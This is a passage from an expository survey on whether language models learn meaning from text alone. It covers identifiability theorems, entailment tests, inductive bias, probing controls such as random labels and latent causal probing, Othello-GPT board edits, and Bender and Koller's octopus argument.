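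A related question is how far the probabilities of the text determine the activations of a model that predicts it. A property of a model is identifiable if all models with the same probabilities must share it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result of this kind for a broad family of networks that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. In these models the probability of token y after context x is

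p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

where f(x) is the final vector for the context and g(y) is the stored vector for the token.

Suppose that a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same length, gives every token the same probability in every context. For any two tokens a and b, the ratio of their probabilities must be the same in both models. The sum in the denominator cancels out of the ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

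(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x)

If each vector has d numbers, d suitable pairs of tokens give d equations that can be solved for f′(x). The solution is f′(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that depends only on the token vectors, so the same linear transformation relates the two models' final vectors in every context.

The proof requires d linearly independent differences between token vectors, a requirement Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This takes at least d + 1 tokens. Large language models usually have far more, and randomly initialised token vectors almost always meet the condition. The theorem also assumes that both models match the true probabilities exactly. In experiments with finite data, Roeder and colleagues found that separately trained models came closer to being linear transformations of each other with more data, larger networks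 and further training.

Vectors that match "up to a linear transformation" can still differ a lot. Suppose a model of the diary has a final vector of two numbers, the first measuring the evidence for rain and the second the evidence for a day off. After one entry, the vector is (2, 1). The stored vector for "umbrella" is (1, 0), so the dot product is 2, and only the evidence for rain affects this word.

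Rotating all of the model's context and token vectors clockwise by 45 degrees turns the context vector into (2.12, −0.71) and the vector for "umbrella" into (0.71, −0.71). Their dot product is still 2, and the dot products of all other pairs are also unchanged, so the rotated model makes identical predictions. But the first number in the context vector is now proportional to the sum of the two kinds of evidence and the second to their difference, so neither number measures rain or the day off alone.

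A linear probe could still recover the evidence for rain, by subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by √2. Any variable that can be read linearly from one model's final vector can be read linearly from the other's, but the direction that encodes it can differ. Even the angle between the directions for rain and the day off isn't fixed, because a linear transformation can also stretch or skew the context vectors if the token vectors change to compensate. Stretching also changes the distances between contexts. A model with one number for each hidden variable fits the text no better than a model that mixes them.

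The theorem also covers only the final vector. Two models with the same final vectors could compute them through quite different earlier layers, where researchers often place their probes.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) remove the diversity condition and allow the two models' vectors to have different dimensions. Suppose the context vectors have three dimensions, while all the differences between token vectors lie in a plane. The component of a context vector perpendicular to that plane adds the same amount to every token's score, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear transformation relates the parts of their vectors that do affect the probabilities. The other parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

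It follows that if one model has a certain kind of linear property that depends only on the parts that matter, every model with the same predictions has it too, which is what their title refers to. An example is a linear probe that recovers the answer the model would give if someone appended the question "Is the text written in English?"

Other common findings lack this guarantee. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Two models that make equal predictions are guaranteed to share this property only in the parts of the vectors that affect the probabilities. Yet researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the full vectors, where large distortions of the other parts would hide them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may happen to meet the diversity condition,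 or that the architecture or training algorithm may favour models without such distortions.

Parts of a model's internal vectors that don't affect the next token can still matter when the model uses those vectors for something else. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives the example of models that continue a chain of reasoning by feeding a vector back into themselves in place of a word. Perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that this will work, because the vectors may vary in directions that don't affect the token probabilities.

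### From vectors to concepts

These theorems compare models only with one another. Marconato and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about hidden variables and note that meaningless strings could in principle have the same linear properties as real words. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, relate the final vector to the latent variables that generated the text.

They assume that the context x and the next token y are independent given the concepts c. The concepts must therefore capture everything in the context that affects the next token. This is a strong assumption for real text. The word "New" makes "York" more likely whatever the topic or tone, so the previous word would have to count as one of the concepts.

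Given this assumption, Bayes' rule yields, for every value of c,

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y)

Liu and colleagues' result follows from averaging the right-hand side over all values of c, weighted by p(c | y). The first term becomes a constant for each token. The second becomes a weighted sum of the logarithms of the beliefs about the concepts, and the third is a remainder. The model's own formula gives another expression for the left-hand side. As in the earlier proof, comparing each token with a reference token removes the denominator, and the diversity condition then makes it possible to solve for the final vector:

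f(x) = A × (the list of log p(c | x) for all values of c) + b − remainder

Here b is a constant vector. The matrix A depends on the token vectors and on how much more strongly each token indicates each value of c than the reference token does.

The other conditions keep the remainder small. Besides the earlier requirement that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts, the distribution p(c | y) must vary little among the tokens being compared, and so must the logarithms of the beliefs after the context and one of those tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that this is plausible because a concept can produce many different tokens. But by Bayes' rule, if p(c | y) varies so little, the more common values of the concepts can hardly change the odds between those tokens, which is an odd requirement for concepts that are supposed to help predict the tokens. Liu and colleagues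 report that experiments on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families agree with the theory, but it is unclear how closely ordinary text meets its conditions.

Even where these conditions hold, recovering the beliefs from the vector may be impossible. The beliefs form a list with an entry for every combination of concept values, so 20 yes-or-no concepts produce 1,048,576 entries. A vector of a few thousand numbers can't preserve every possible list of that length, so different beliefs may produce the same vector. This is less of a problem if the concepts are nearly independent given the context, because a few numbers can then summarise the whole list.

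The theorem also takes the set of concepts as given, so it can't be used to decide between rain and the broken car. If a diary met all the conditions and fitted both equally well, the equation would hold for either.

### What assertions can reveal

Programmers often check their code with assertions, such as "assert x == 3", and they mostly write ones they expect to be true. A learner that never ran a program could use these lines as evidence of what the code means. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much meaning a learner could recover from such evidence.

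They gave an imaginary learner more help than any corpus could by letting it ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After a finite number of questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A separate program without access to the oracle then has to decide, from two representations and a context, whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

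A learner can give equal expressions the same representation just by asking whether pairs of expressions are equal, if each expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. Merrill and colleagues call such a language strongly transparent. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first match. The position of that string in the order is the expression's representation. "2 + 6" and "4 + 4" have the same first match, so they get the same representation. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself.

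A learner may fail when the value of an expression can depend on its context. In one family of languages, each program contains a number and a function that tests whether the number is below a limit. The limit is the same throughout a language, but no program states it. The learner has to represent the function and the expression "True" so that a second program can use the representations to tell when the two are equal.

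If the limit is infinite, the two expressions are always equal, so every question gets the answer "yes". The learner must stop somewhere, say after testing numbers up to 1,000. But a limit of 1,001 would have produced the same answers, and with that limit they differ for every number from 1,001 upwards. So no learner can succeed for every possible limit. In Jin and Rinard's terms, the outcomes up to 1,000 are bound and the larger ones are free. A learner that prefers simple rules might guess that there is no limit, which would be right for one language in the family and wrong for all the others.

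Merrill and colleagues present this as evidence that systems trained only on text face fundamental limits. However, running the programs wouldn't solve the problem, because each run also tests only one number. Any learner with finite evidence faces the same obstacle, even if it has access to more than text. The standard is also very strict, since the learner must be right about numbers of every size. Merrill and colleagues point out that if the numbers have a known maximum, repeatedly halving the range of possible limits is enough, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million.

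A follow-up, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), tested the effect of transparency on real networks. It reports that models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language could compare and evaluate them consistently, and that removing only the transparency substantially reduced performance. This drop does not follow from the theorem alone, because some languages without strong transparency can still be learned from assertions.

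### Entailment and the habits of writers

In ordinary prose, the hidden variable may be what the writer believes about the world. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, showed that sentence probabilities can then reveal one part of meaning, namely which sentences entail which others. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat".

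Their simplest speaker chooses at random among the sentences he believes are true. Suppose John is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three cats, and the only available sentences are "John has no cats", "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". The speaker knows the number of cats and says two sentences, possibly the same one twice. He says "at least two" twice with probability 1/8, and "at least two" followed by "at least one" with the same probability. But he says "at least one" twice with probability 3/8, and "at least one" followed by "at least two" with probability only 1/8, because he sometimes knows that John has exactly one cat and then cannot say "at least two".

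This illustrates their first theorem, that x entails y exactly when this speaker is as likely to say x and then y as to say x twice. Someone with the exact probabilities could therefore test for entailment without knowing what any sentence means.

Their second theorem covers more realistic speakers, who try to convey information and keep their texts short. Entailment then holds exactly when

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

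where "end" means that the speaker stops. The ratio on the left measures how likely the speaker is to continue with y after x, compared with stopping. If x entails y, adding y is as redundant as saying y twice, so the two sides are equal.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that finding the probabilities of four-word sentences by counting them in a corpus would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3's training data contained. Ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as many. A language model would therefore have to estimate the probabilities of sentences it had never seen, and its estimates would depend on its inductive bias.

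Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama-2. The theory predicted low scores for entailed pairs, since speakers who avoid redundancy rarely say what they have already implied. On broad collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished entailed pairs from others better than chance, but the entailed pairs tended to score higher. Models that predicted text better generally also did better on the test when its direction was reversed, which suggests that they had learned something real about how people write. For sentences with "and" and "or", the original direction worked better.

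To find out why, Merrill, Wu and colleagues looked for redundancy in real text. After excluding false matches by hand, they found that the preceding five sentences entailed 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles. By their estimate, a speaker who avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. They suggest that people often restate things to explain them.

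The text contained evidence about entailment, but how to interpret it depended on how people choose what to write. Someone who trusted the original theory would have classified sentence pairs worse than chance on most of the broad collections. Independent labels for the pairs revealed the error. If nobody has labels for a hidden variable, a mistaken assumption about writers could go unnoticed.

### Equal loss and different behaviour

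A model's loss can also fail to determine its behaviour. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that a very low loss, even on new text, doesn't explain many of the abilities people value in language models. Their simplest example is a language in which every sequence consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules describe this language: each sequence has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b.

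The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability in the training data. A model still has to assign probabilities to its continuations, but these probabilities don't affect the loss. The model could add two "b"s to satisfy the first rule, or continue in some other way, and be just as good a model of the language.

Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on the language, then gave them eight-letter prompts that broke the second rule. The models' completions followed the first rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, up from 0% before training. The researchers also trained two other kinds of model, one with an added objective that encouraged following the first rule on such prompts and one with an objective that discouraged it. All three kinds reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test sequences, but their behaviour on the unusual prompts varied widely.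 Because the loss did not determine how often the models followed the first rule on these prompts, Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias.

Almost every sequence may have some tiny probability of appearing in real text, in which case a perfect model would be unique. But trained models are only approximately right, and two models with small average errors can still behave very differently on some prompts. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for the mixtures of hidden Markov models that Xie and colleagues used to explain learning from prompts. The proof starts with a model that learns from prompts and swaps its most likely answer with the runner-up, but only after certain long prompts, which the altered model then answers wrongly. These prompts are so rare in the training distribution that the average difference between the two models' predictions can be made arbitrarily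 small. This is a problem for any explanation of learning from prompts that relies only on a low loss.

Models with identical predictions for every input may still respond differently to further training. In the diary model, multiplying the context vectors by 10 and dividing the token vectors by 10 leaves all probabilities unchanged. Suppose someone then trains only the token vectors, by ordinary gradient descent. The gradient for a token vector is proportional to the context vector, so it is 10 times as large as it was before the rescaling. Computing the scores multiplies the resulting change by the larger context vector, so at the same step size the scores initially change 100 times as fast. Reizinger and colleagues cite a case in which models with the same loss after initial training differed by 10% in accuracy after further training on another task.

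### Where inductive bias has to decide

In the robot world, unlimited training text would fix the probability of every next action after any pair of grids and any partial program that occurs in the data. If the diversity condition held, the text would also fix the final vectors up to a linear transformation. A model could compute these probabilities by estimating the grids in between, or by tracking only how the current grid differs from the final one. If it does estimate the intermediate grids, several values for the early ones may still fit the data, unless something makes the model treat an action the same way at every step. Its inductive bias also determines how it arranges the robot's position and direction in its activations, and what it does with programs longer than any in the corpus.

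With a million samples instead of an unlimited number, inductive bias also affects the bound outcomes. Most combinations of starting grid and program never appear in the samples, so the model has to generalise from those that do. It can only do this well if it tends to learn rules that hold across many grids rather than separate facts about each one.

Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive bias to a prior distribution over models, because training reaches some of the equally good solutions more often than others. Comparing losses can't show which solutions training favours, since they all have the same loss. The evidence has to come from the model's activations, or from its behaviour on inputs where the solutions give different outputs.

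## Telling what the model has learned from what the probe has learned

A probe is trained on the right answers, so its accuracy reflects what it has learned as well as what the model has learned. Suppose a model of the diary kept the last ten entries in its activations but computed nothing about the weather. A researcher with the weather records could train a flexible probe on these activations, and the probe could learn how "umbrella" and "garden" relate to the chance of rain. It might then be as accurate as a probe trained on a model that did track the weather.

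In the robot world, a model might keep only the starting grid and a list of the actions so far. A probe trained on the intermediate grids could then learn what each action does and compute those grids from that record. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis.

Linear probes reduce the problem because they can compute less. But they can still memorise a surprising amount, and they miss anything the model encodes nonlinearly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the probe's contribution and subtract it.

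### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave their probes a second task that the model could not have learned. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

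A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed its accuracy on the real labels and raised its selectivity to 16.6 points.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, and that probes use the word to guess its part of speech.

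*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb. The best strategy is then to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, which is quite unlike analysing a sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success with random labels is due to the probe alone. If the activations make each word easy to identify, some of that success is due to the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

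Researchers still use random labels and sometimes adapt them to address a specific concern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

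*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. This inference can fail in the robot world. Random labels for the intermediate grids would have no connection with the actions, so a probe could not work them out by running the program. A probe that ran the program itself could still do well on the real task, so it would appear highly selective even if the model had only kept a record of the text.

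### The same programs with different meanings

To separate what the model had learned from what the probe had learned, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and changed what the actions mean. They had the model write programs, recorded its activations after each action, and averaged them over the layers. From these averages, their probes predicted where the robot was at that point relative to its start, which direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it.

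They then worked out where the robot would have gone under different meanings, and trained new probes to predict those features from the same activations. One version exchanged "turn_left" and "turn_right". Another, which they called adversarial, changed the meanings of all five actions. If the activations contained only a list of actions, the new probes would just have had to learn different definitions, and should have done about as well as the originals. They did worse, as these scores show (each is the geometric mean of the accuracies for the three features, in per cent):

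| Probe | True meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The differences are smallest for the deepest probe, presumably because it can do more of the work of translating between meanings.

The comparison also ruled out a false positive. About a fifth of the way through training, the model responded to every prompt with the same program, nine "pick_marker" actions in a row. Probes scored well at this stage because the robot never moved. But they scored equally well with left and right swapped, so subtracting one score from the other removed the apparent evidence of learning.

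The evidence that the model represented grids it had not yet reached was weaker. The deepest probe scored 77.3% for the features two actions ahead, slightly better than the 75.6% from assuming that nothing would change. One action ahead, however, it scored 79.2%, below the 83.9% from the same assumption.

Jin and Rinard later identified two flaws in this study. First, the model wrote its programs after reading the final grid, which the true rules had produced. Its activations could therefore have contained information about those rules that came from the prompt rather than from training. Second, the adversarial version redefined "put_marker" and "pick_marker", which normally affect none of the three features, as turns. This may have made the new task harder regardless of what the model had learned.

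### Training on some grids and testing on others

Jin and Rinard's later method, latent causal probing, avoids both flaws. They sampled 500,000 programs of 1 to 15 actions at random and showed the model the starting grid twice, instead of the starting and final grids, so the prompt contained no evidence about what the actions do. However, two identical grids specify a program that leaves the grid unchanged, and the program that followed usually changed it. This mismatch may have made the model's activations less informative than they would be for ordinary text.

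The researchers also separated the bound grids, those after 6 to 10 actions, from the free ones before and after them. A probe can train on either kind and take its test on either kind, which gives four combinations:

| Training grids | Test grids | What the score measures, according to Jin and Rinard |
|---|---|---|
| bound | bound | deductive knowledge |
| bound | free | inductive bias |
| free | bound | deductive bias |
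| free | free | inductive knowledge |

The text determines some grids and leaves others open. "Knowledge" here means information that a probe can extract when it is trained and tested on the same kind of grid. "Bias" concerns whether what the probe learns from one kind also works for the other. For inductive bias, the probe is trained on determined grids and tested on open ones. For deductive bias, it is trained on open grids and tested on whether what it learns is consistent with the determined ones.

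The score for inductive bias is also evidence about the model's inductive bias in the usual sense. If the model had represented the early grids according to the rival rules, in which "put_marker" sends the robot to a random place, a probe trained on later grids would probably have decoded them incorrectly. But the split also coincides with the number of actions, so the score depends on whether the model encodes grids the same way early and late in a program.

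### Three routes from the rules to the score

The true rules of the robot world can affect a probe's score because they shape the text the model trains on, the labels the probe learns from, and the answers researchers use to score the probe. Only the effect through the model's training text is evidence about what the model has learned.

Jin and Rinard isolate this route with causal mediation analysis. In their office example, rain leads people to bring umbrellas partly by changing the weather forecast. To find the forecast's contribution, we would compare ordinary rainy days with rainy days when someone made the weather station forecast sun. The equivalent for a probe is to retrain the model on text generated by different rules but keep the probe's labels and test answers the same.

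Let M be the true rules and M′ a set in which the actions have different meanings. Write acc(A, B) for the expected accuracy when the model trains on text from rules A and the probe's labels and test answers come from rules B. The effect of the model's training is then

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Calculating the second term would require a new model, which is expensive if the model is large. Jin and Rinard avoid this by choosing rules M′ that meet two conditions:

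acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)

acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

These mean that the alternative rules must be at least as easy to probe as the true ones, both when the model has trained on the rules being probed and when it has trained on the other set. Since acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), subtracting it from acc(M, M) leaves no more than subtracting acc(M′, M) would:

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

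The right-hand side needs only the existing model and two probes. If it is positive, the effect of the model's training must be positive too.

The requirement that acc(M′, M′) be at least acc(M, M) gives the same guarantee with the two sets of rules exchanged:

acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

So a positive result doesn't depend on which rules trained the model and which served as the baseline. Jin and Rinard also claim in their proof that the exchanged effect, on the left here, is at least as large as the original, which doesn't follow. Suppose acc(M, M) and acc(M′, M′) are both 60%, acc(M, M′) is 50% and acc(M′, M) is 40%. Both conditions hold, but the original effect is 20 points and the exchanged one is 10. This mistake doesn't affect the argument, which only needs both effects to be positive.

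In the main experiment, "turn_right" means turn left, "turn_left" means move, and "move" means turn right. Jin and Rinard consider the conditions satisfied because the two sets of rules are symmetric. Renaming the three actions turns one corpus into the other, so a model should find both equally easy to learn, and acc(M′, M′) should equal acc(M, M).

For the other condition, renaming the actions in acc(M′, M) gives the accuracy for labels that rotate the three meanings in the opposite direction. Reflecting every grid left to right then converts one rotation into the other, so the two accuracies should also be equal, unless the order in which the model reads the squares matters.

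### What the robot experiment found

Jin and Rinard tested the same kind of transformer as before, using a linear probe, a probe with one hidden layer, and a probe with two. By the end of training, the difference between the true and altered meanings was positive for every probe in all four combinations. The linear probe always had the lowest accuracy and the smallest difference.

For the two kinds of knowledge, they give approximate figures for the deeper probes. Subtracting the part they credit to the model shows how well the probes did with the altered meanings:

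| Probe | What it measures | Accuracy, true meanings | Credited to the model | Accuracy, altered meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one hidden layer | deductive knowledge | 48% | 12 points | 36% |
| one hidden layer | inductive knowledge | 52% | 4 points | 48% |
| two hidden layers | deductive knowledge | 51% | 15 points | 36% |
| two hidden layers | inductive knowledge | 58% | 7 points | 51% |

The probe given the true meanings was more accurate on the free grids than on the bound ones, but this doesn't show that the model represented the free grids better. A probe given the wrong meanings was also much more accurate on the free grids, and the part of the accuracy credited to the model was smaller. One likely reason is that many of the free grids come after only a few actions, when the robot can't have gone far from its start.

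The accuracy with altered meanings depends on what the model has learned as well as on the probe's ability, because "put_marker" and "pick_marker" kept their meanings and a model that tracked the true grids would contain some information useful for the altered ones. The credited points therefore measure how much better the activations suit the true rules than one particular alternative.

The choice of alternative therefore matters. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "move" and "turn_left", the results were nearly identical to those of the main experiment. When they swapped "turn_left" and "turn_right", the differences were essentially noise around zero. They explain that swapping left and right usually mirrors the robot's path across the line along which it started, so the new labels are very similar to the old ones. A probe that can read the true path needs little extra work to produce its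 mirror image.

This explanation is plausible, but the 2023 study found differences of 1.7 to 5.9 points for the robot's current state with the same exchange. The model in that study had read the final grid, which reveals whether "turn_left" means left, so the earlier differences may have come partly from the prompt. The two experiments also differed in other ways.

Jin and Rinard argue that a positive result with one valid baseline is enough to accept the hypothesis, and that a null result with one is no reason to reject it. This follows from the inequality if the accuracies are exact. But researchers who try many baselines on a finite sample would expect some positive results by chance, so they should report every baseline they tried.

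### How far the inference goes

A positive difference shows that training on text from the true rules changed the model's activations in a way that helps a probe recover the true grids. This rules out the simplest version of the syntactic record hypothesis, in which activations store the actions as arbitrary symbols. It does not rule out a more sophisticated version, in which training gave "turn_left" and "turn_right" related vectors because they play related roles in the programs. A probe could then learn the true rules more easily than the altered ones, even if the model never calculated an intermediate grid.

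The difference also can't show that the representation is complete, or that the model uses it to choose the next action. *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (Jin, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers both robot studies, describes the results as strong evidence that language models can induce the latent variables behind their training data. The results are good evidence that this model learned something about those variables, but weaker evidence that it tracked the robot accurately, since at most 15 points were credited to the model in the two measurements above.

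The method also requires researchers to know what the text would have been if the hidden rules had been different. That is easy in the robot world but hard for ordinary prose. Jin and Rinard ask what the data would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb. They conclude that a baseline which leaves the text unchanged can't work, because both sets of rules would then produce the same model. The diary has this problem, since swapping the weather and the broken car would change the labels but none of the words.

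Few studies appear to have used or criticized latent causal probing since 2024. Recent studies tend to rely on random labels, comparisons between models or changes to activations. These methods don't require knowing how the text would have differed under other rules.

Some philosophers defend a more modest reading of probes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether sentences were true but failed on negated sentences, which suggests that they had detected some other property that usually accompanied truth. It argues that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information correlated with the variable being probed. If every probe fails, that is evidence that the activations don't carry such information.

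Information in the activations is interesting only if the model has also done something to make it available. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes that a network has learned a model of some part of the world only if no function as simple as the probe could read it from the input. For instance, finding yesterday's word in the diary model's activations with a linear probe would not count, because a linear probe could also read it from the text. A linear readout of the chance of rain after a long run of entries would be more impressive.

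### Changing the board inside Othello-GPT

Changing a model's activations and watching its output tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds, which the probe's accuracy can't show. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, described in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own.

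Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each move was a single token naming a square, so the colours of the discs never appeared in the training data. The model's most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, and removing a quarter of the possible games from its training raised this to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Classifying squares only as occupied or empty would have been too easy, because discs stay on the board and a linear function of the moves can find the occupied squares. Linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares at best, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at best, compared with more than 25% on the untrained network.

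Next, Li and colleagues edited the board. To change the disc on E6 from white to black, for example, they adjusted the model's activations by gradient descent until the probe classified E6 as black, let the next layer run, and repeated the adjustment there. One edit was not enough because later layers could partly restore the original board using information from earlier moves. Finally, they compared the model's most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

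Measured against the new board, the edit reduced the average number of errors in the model's predictions from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. If the probe had calculated the board on its own from a list of moves, we would have no reason to expect edits based on it to make the model predict the legal moves for a new board.

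The high error rate of the linear probes depended on the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) used the same trained model but classified discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes then had an error rate below 10%, and adding a vector to the activations was enough to edit the model's representation of the board. A black disc belongs to the current player on some turns and to the opponent on others, so a linear probe for colour would have to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it was, which linear functions can't do in general. A probe may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong description of the hidden variable.

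Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that the earlier probes might have detected spurious correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when trained on the full set of random games. They then looked for a linear map, essentially a rotation, that would align one model's final activations with another's, instead of probing for the board. The aligned vectors were highly similar, in some cases even when the map was learned without matched pairs of positions.

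Yuan and Søgaard regard this as much stronger evidence than the original experiments. However, Marconato and colleagues proved that models that make the same predictions must agree, up to a linear transformation, in the parts of their final vectors that affect those predictions. Similar final vectors may therefore reflect similar predictions about legal moves. Finding the same structure in several models makes it less likely that the structure is an accident of one network, but is not direct evidence that it represents a board.

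In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on two games with different rules. One variant flips only the outermost discs in a captured line, and another removes captured discs instead of flipping them. The same opening moves can therefore lead to different boards, much as the same robot program leads to different grids under different meanings.

In a model trained on two such games, probes for one game could edit the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probes. This suggests the model used a shared format for both boards. It also means that a successful edit doesn't show which game's rules a representation belongs to. Chawla and colleagues addressed this by locating activations in the middle layers that encoded which game was being played. Changing these activations switched the rules the model applied to an ambiguous opening, while a matched control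 edit did not.

Their board edits added a large vector in all eight layers at once, which they acknowledge may have been more than necessary. Strong edits can change the output by damaging unrelated information. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires edits to affect only their target, and compares them with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target.

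### Information that edits do not reach

Editing information that a probe reads easily may have little effect on the model's output. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a single-author preprint from a company, tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. On four kinds of task, linear probes could read the target variable from the residual stream almost perfectly by step 1,000 at every model size. Xun then added a vector along the probe's direction at a single layer and measured how the model's preference for the right answer changed.

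In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was no different from that of random edits of the same size. Four of the other five, all early in training, made the answers worse. Larger edits didn't help in the cases with no effect.

This is a good reason not to assume that a probe's direction can be used to control the model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the models ignored the variables. The direction that best separates two classes may not be the one that later layers use, and later layers can undo an edit to a single layer, as they partly did in Othello-GPT. The variables were also readable so early that the prompts may have revealed them almost directly. If so, the models had not learned them, by the standard that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose.

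Latent causal probing requires researchers to imagine how the training text would have differed, whereas an edit requires a clear prediction of how the output should change. In Othello, the rules provide that prediction for every board. If researchers edited a model's estimate of a writer's mood, many continuations would be reasonable, so it would be much harder to tell whether they had changed the estimate of mood or of something that usually goes with it.

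## Colour, space and the senses learned from text

Colours, smells and the feel of a rope are the hardest cases for a text-only model, because people learn about them through their senses. A programmer could describe a robot's position on a grid completely in symbols, even if the text leaves it out, but it is much less clear that any description could convey what red looks like. A well-known, broader argument is that a learner with only text can't acquire the meaning of any word.

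### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics. Over time it learns to predict how B will reply to A, and it may notice that certain words occur in similar contexts. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

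The octopus could probably manage small talk, because its purpose is mainly social and it only needs to be coherent. A then sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. The octopus can't build the catapult because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It can still answer "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote this in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but according to Bender and Koller, only because A assumes the writer meant something. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires matching words to real objects.

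Their argument has five steps:

1. The octopus receives only form, the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or pulses in a cable.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone contains too little information to determine this relation.
4. The octopus therefore can't learn meaning, however many messages it intercepts.
5. Some tasks require meaning, so its use of language will eventually go wrong.

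Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding e means recovering i. An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context and can, for example, be tested for truth against a model of the world. Bender and Koller argue that a learner can't work out either kind of meaning from form.

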